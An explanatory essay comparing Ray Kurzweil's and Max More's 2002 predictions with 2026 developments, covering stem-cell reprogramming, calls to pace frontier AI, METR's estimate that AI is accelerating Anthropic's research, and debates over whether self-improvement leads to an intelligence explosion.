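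Kurzweil also argued that software gives better value over time. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech-recognition program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. It needed three hours of training and could not follow continuous speech. By 2002, a $50 program could follow continuous speech, knew 100,000 words and needed five minutes of training. Some of this progress came from the faster computers that ran the newer program, so it doesn't show how quickly software improves by itself.

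### Stem cells and the stones in the stream

Kurzweil compared cultural and religious resistance to stones in a stream, which the water flows around. His example was the dispute over stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue. At the time, scientists obtained the most versatile stem cells from human embryos. Opponents wanted to ban therapeutic cloning, which creates an embryo from a patient's own cell to harvest matching stem cells. Kurzweil called such a ban "ignorant and destructive", but believed the controversy had sped up work on turning one type of cell directly into another. He wrote that scientists were "not that far" from this method, which would make embryos and egg cells unnecessary.

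Kurzweil was right about the science. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi at Kyoto University used four genes to turn mouse skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells. In 2007 Yamanaka's group and James Thomson's in Wisconsin did the same with human cells, and in 2012 Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery. Their method first returns a cell to an embryo-like state, a stage Kurzweil had hoped to skip. Other researchers skipped it in 2010 by turning mouse skin cells directly into nerve cells.

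His claim about the cause is harder to support. Concern about using embryos helped motivate Yamanaka, but he began the project in Japan before the American restrictions of 2001. He also chose his candidate genes largely from research on embryonic stem cells. The new route therefore depended on the kind of research that opponents wanted to limit, and stricter limits might have delayed it.

Even a temporary delay can lead to deaths, as More had warned. Surgeons first transplanted tissue made from reprogrammed cells into a patient in 2014, eight years after the experiment in mice. Most of that time went into making the cells safe and testing them, which would have been necessary whatever the law on embryos. Reprogrammed cells did get researchers around the limits on embryo research, as Kurzweil predicted, but turning them into a treatment still required the slow steps that More had described.

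### Trying to slow AI on purpose

In 2002 both men imagined that resistance would come from religious and cultural movements, but in 2026 many of the people who build AI asked for a way to slow it down. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signers included chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

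Competition is one reason to involve governments. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no single company can risk slowing down by itself. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that does so alone loses ground to the others. Kurzweil relied on competition to remove organisations that change too slowly, and here it also disadvantages those that slow down deliberately.

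Governments had already shown they could hold back individual products. Fortune (2026) reports that US export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of use for several weeks. OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to parts of it after officials found it had similar capabilities. Such measures lengthen the delay between invention and use, but they don't stop a company from developing its next model.

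Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also wanted to slow development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, getting companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

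Politicians were slower to respond. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that President Trump and Congress were not rushing to act. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reported that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws or real enforcement, while models kept getting more powerful.

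By then, Amodei (2026) had outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model (one that advances the state of the art) to help build later models. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objected that the plan as a whole would impose costs that large companies could afford but start-ups could not.

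Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving near a cliff in fog. After reading about the 14 days, he corrected the slower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

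A waiting period would probably delay superintelligence only a little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. This illustrates Kurzweil's stream well, although the result depends on the forecasting model's assumptions. Even the 126-day delay is well short of the year or two that Amodei wanted.

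According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project has proposed a much larger slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040. That is still five years before Kurzweil's date for the Singularity.

So far, these efforts have delayed particular models by weeks without visibly slowing the field. This fits Kurzweil's expectation that resistance would make little difference, but it doesn't show that halting progress is "essentially impossible", because no government has yet tried to enforce a general limit on AI development. Amodei also considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he thinks people can still choose the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doesn't trust Amodei's company to regulate itself, but agrees that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", since regulation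 changes what is profitable. More took much the same position in 2002.

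## Is AI moving quickly from human level to superintelligence?

More also doubted that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI. In his 1998 critique of Vinge, he was sure that human-level AI would come and granted that faster computers would then speed it up. But he argued that speed alone would not give a machine a richer imagination or help it follow longer chains of reasoning, and Vinge himself had remarked that a very fast dog still can't play chess.

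More pointed out that a group of human researchers can match one fast thinker by dividing up the work, and that human scientists haven't made themselves much smarter despite always having human-level intelligence. He concluded that faster thinking would make little difference without better ideas about intelligence. He thought millions of fast minds working together would bring impressively fast improvements, but not a sudden break.

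More's comparison with human scientists is flawed because AI researchers routinely copy a program, alter the copy and check whether it performs better, which nobody can do with a neuroscientist's brain. A program that does AI research can therefore work on its own successor. More was right that it would still have to wait for experiments, because each test takes time and computing power.

The economist Robin Hanson, who also responded to Vinge in 1998, questioned whether self-improvement would lead to an explosion in intelligence. A machine that makes itself 1 per cent smarter can use the gain to find the next 1 per cent sooner, but this leads to an explosion only if each step is about as hard as the last. Hanson expected the easy improvements to run out, as they do for students and factory workers, who learn quickly at first and then slow down. Computers had already made chip designers far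 more productive, but Moore's law hadn't sped up, because the chips had become harder to design.

### Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain

Kurzweil answered that a machine with human abilities would keep the advantages computers already had, including accuracy, speed and the ability to share knowledge instantly. It would therefore pass human intelligence soon after matching it.

Reaching human level was the harder part, because by Kurzweil's estimate software improved much more slowly than processors. He therefore proposed to copy the software of intelligence from the brain. In his 2002 discussion with More, Kurzweil claimed that researchers had already modelled at least two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected detailed models of the rest within about 25 years.

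He also argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple. The human genome compresses to about 23 million bytes, by his estimate, and only half of that describes the brain's initial state. But a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, because growth and experience add most of the detail.

Neuroscientists are a long way from Kurzweil's goal. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 another team mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with some 200,000 cells. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013 with the aim of simulating a human brain and ended in 2023 without doing so. A wiring diagram also isn't enough to make a working model, because it doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with learning.

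Today's AI came mainly from training artificial neural networks on data. These networks are loosely based on an idea from biology, that many simple units can learn by adjusting the connections between them. Companies train them to predict enormous amounts of text, then train them further on tasks with feedback. Nobody had to work out how each region of the brain operates. Kurzweil's genome argument fits this method rather well, because the program that trains a network is short and the network gets most of its complexity from data.

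Kurzweil can still claim some credit for his 2029 date for human-level AI. He told More that copying the brain was only one way to get there, and that he used it to show that at least one way existed. His forecast also relied on cheap computation, which made it practical to train large networks. Computing power turned out more expensive than his curve implied, but AI companies made up for this by spending far more on it. The 2029 date may prove nearly right partly because these two errors offset each other. That gives little support to his date of 2045, which also depends on nanotechnology and on links between brains and computers.

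### The bet with Kapor

Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor have a $20,000 bet on the Turing test that runs until the end of 2029, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil expected a machine to learn what it needed from scanned books. Kapor doubted this, arguing that people learn mainly from living in a body. Language models have shown that machines can learn a great deal from text, so Kurzweil was closer to right about this than about the brain.

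Language models have already passed easier versions of the Turing test. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported in 2025, judges exchanged messages with a person and a program for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers had instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges chose it as the person 73 per cent of the time. In *AI has passed the Turing test* (June 2026), Rao reported that two language models had convinced people that they were human.

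The wager requires a much harder test. Each of three judges interviews the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. The short tests don't settle the bet, because a judge with two hours can probe for inconsistencies that wouldn't show up in five minutes of small talk.

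Even if Kurzweil won, we would learn little about superintelligence. A program has to hide its superhuman speed and knowledge to pass as a person, and one that fails may still be an excellent AI researcher.

### AI that speeds up AI research

More's argument can now be tested directly, because AI companies use their models to build better ones. An early example was AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best. In May 2025 the company reported that AlphaEvolve had cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent.

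Progress in programming has been rapid since then. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had estimated that the time horizon doubled every five and a half months. In April, Kokotajlo cut the estimate to four months, which means an eightfold increase in a year. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

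The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

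METR relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reported that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the change.

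The estimate is uncertain, as other reasonable analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggested this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. Most of the tests have clear answers, so progress on vaguer work could be slower.

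Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could also be read as showing one jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. That reading is hard to reconcile with the scores of unreleased models. METR's conclusion is credible because METR had access to the evidence and wasn't paid, but data from a second company would strengthen it considerably.

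### How a tenfold speed-up becomes a twofold one

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

AI improves through more training compute and through better software, which gets more out of each unit of compute. If both normally contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software normally contributes twice as much as compute, it must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate.

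Better software in turn requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

rate of software progress ∝ √(research work × experimental compute)

If experimental compute stays the same, researchers must work four to nine times as fast to make software progress two to three times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because easy discoveries get used up sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

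People can misjudge such gains. In an earlier METR experiment, published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools are much better now, but the experiment is a reason not to treat the staff's figure as a measurement.

Cotra compares the tenfold gain to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. More considered almost exactly this case in 1998 and expected little change from speed alone. Thinking ten times faster makes progress only about twice as fast, because experiments still take time and compute. This partly supports More, but doubling the pace of a whole field is still a large effect.

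### Does the acceleration feed itself?

A single doubling of pace could be the one-off gain that Hanson described, but an intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next come sooner. In the modern version of the dispute, researchers ask how many times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort behind it doubles, a number they call r.

Suppose software quality A depends on accumulated research effort E, so that A = E^r. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort accumulates in proportion to software quality:

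dE/dt = E^r

This is the growth equation, with exponent r, that distinguished Kurzweil's surge from an infinite spike. Each doubling of effort takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes twelve months.

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 18.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
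| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 7.9 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

Below 1, progress slows down even though AI keeps improving. Above 1, it speeds up until some limit outside the equation applies.

Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, think r is probably above 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued this in 2025, using records of how quickly algorithms became more efficient as research effort grew. In a later paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60 per cent chance that fully automating AI research would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would produce more than ten.

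The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters haven't provided enough evidence for it. Like Hanson, he expects good ideas to get harder to find. He cites economists who found that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

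That example doesn't show that r is below 1. An 18-fold increase in research effort is just over four doublings. Over the same roughly four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of chip density, even though ideas were getting harder to find. People did the research, and their number grew slowly, so chip design didn't explode. If better chips had directly produced more chip researchers, the same returns would have been more than enough for an explosion.

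Thorstad has a stronger argument about what researchers are measuring. Computing power has grown exponentially, but performance in many fields has improved only steadily. In chess, each doubling of computing power adds a roughly fixed number of rating points. A program can therefore double in efficiency many times without becoming many times more intelligent. Forethought could reply that chess ratings use a kind of logarithmic scale, on which a fixed gain multiplies the odds of winning. The two sides can agree on r for software efficiency and still disagree about how much more a system can do after each doubling.

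METR's assessment doesn't give a value for r. Training compute grew throughout the period, so AI could have sped up research even with r below 1. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The public evidence shows that AI is speeding up its own development, but not yet that the process can keep accelerating by itself.

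### Forecasts in late 2026

METR's estimate changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts within days. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts than before. Even the group's most aggressive model then gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would make progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. The group now calculates that METR's figures imply a speed-up at least that large.

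In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire its human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They compared several methods:

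| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in software speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

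The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most rely on data from Anthropic. The first method gives a later date if the model also has to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

Others expect a longer wait. The researcher Ege Erdil has argued that AI will take much longer to automate most work, partly because he doubts that AI research can keep speeding itself up without much more computing power.

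### Where More and Kurzweil stand now

More's idea that change might accelerate without an intelligence explosion works if r is below 1, because growing investment in chips and research can then speed up progress for a time without causing a runaway. He is much more cautious about the near term than today's forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who expect the decisive step within about a year.

Kurzweil has kept both his dates but changed what he predicts for them. In 2002 he predicted that by 2029 a machine would be able to pass the Turing test and scientists would have reverse-engineered the brain. In recent years he has predicted that AI will match human experts in every field by that year, which is harder than passing the Turing test and doesn't require anyone to understand the brain.

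The meaning of Kurzweil's 2045 date has shifted. In his 2005 book, he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. In September 2026, itmania.hu's Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* described his Singularity as a merger with AI that could multiply people's own intelligence a million times. This newer definition depends on people connecting themselves to machines as well as on how much the machines can do.

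This helps explain the gap between his dates, since superintelligent machines could exist for years before most people had any direct link to them. He regards AI as an extension of humanity rather than a rival. "That's a way of us expanding who we are," he says in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026). He also advises Subsense, a start-up that wants to connect brains to computers without surgery, using nanoparticles taken in through the nose, according to Oreskovic's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026). Such a device would have to pass safety trials in people, so the delays More described are now more likely to affect Kurzweil's 2045 date than his 2029 date.
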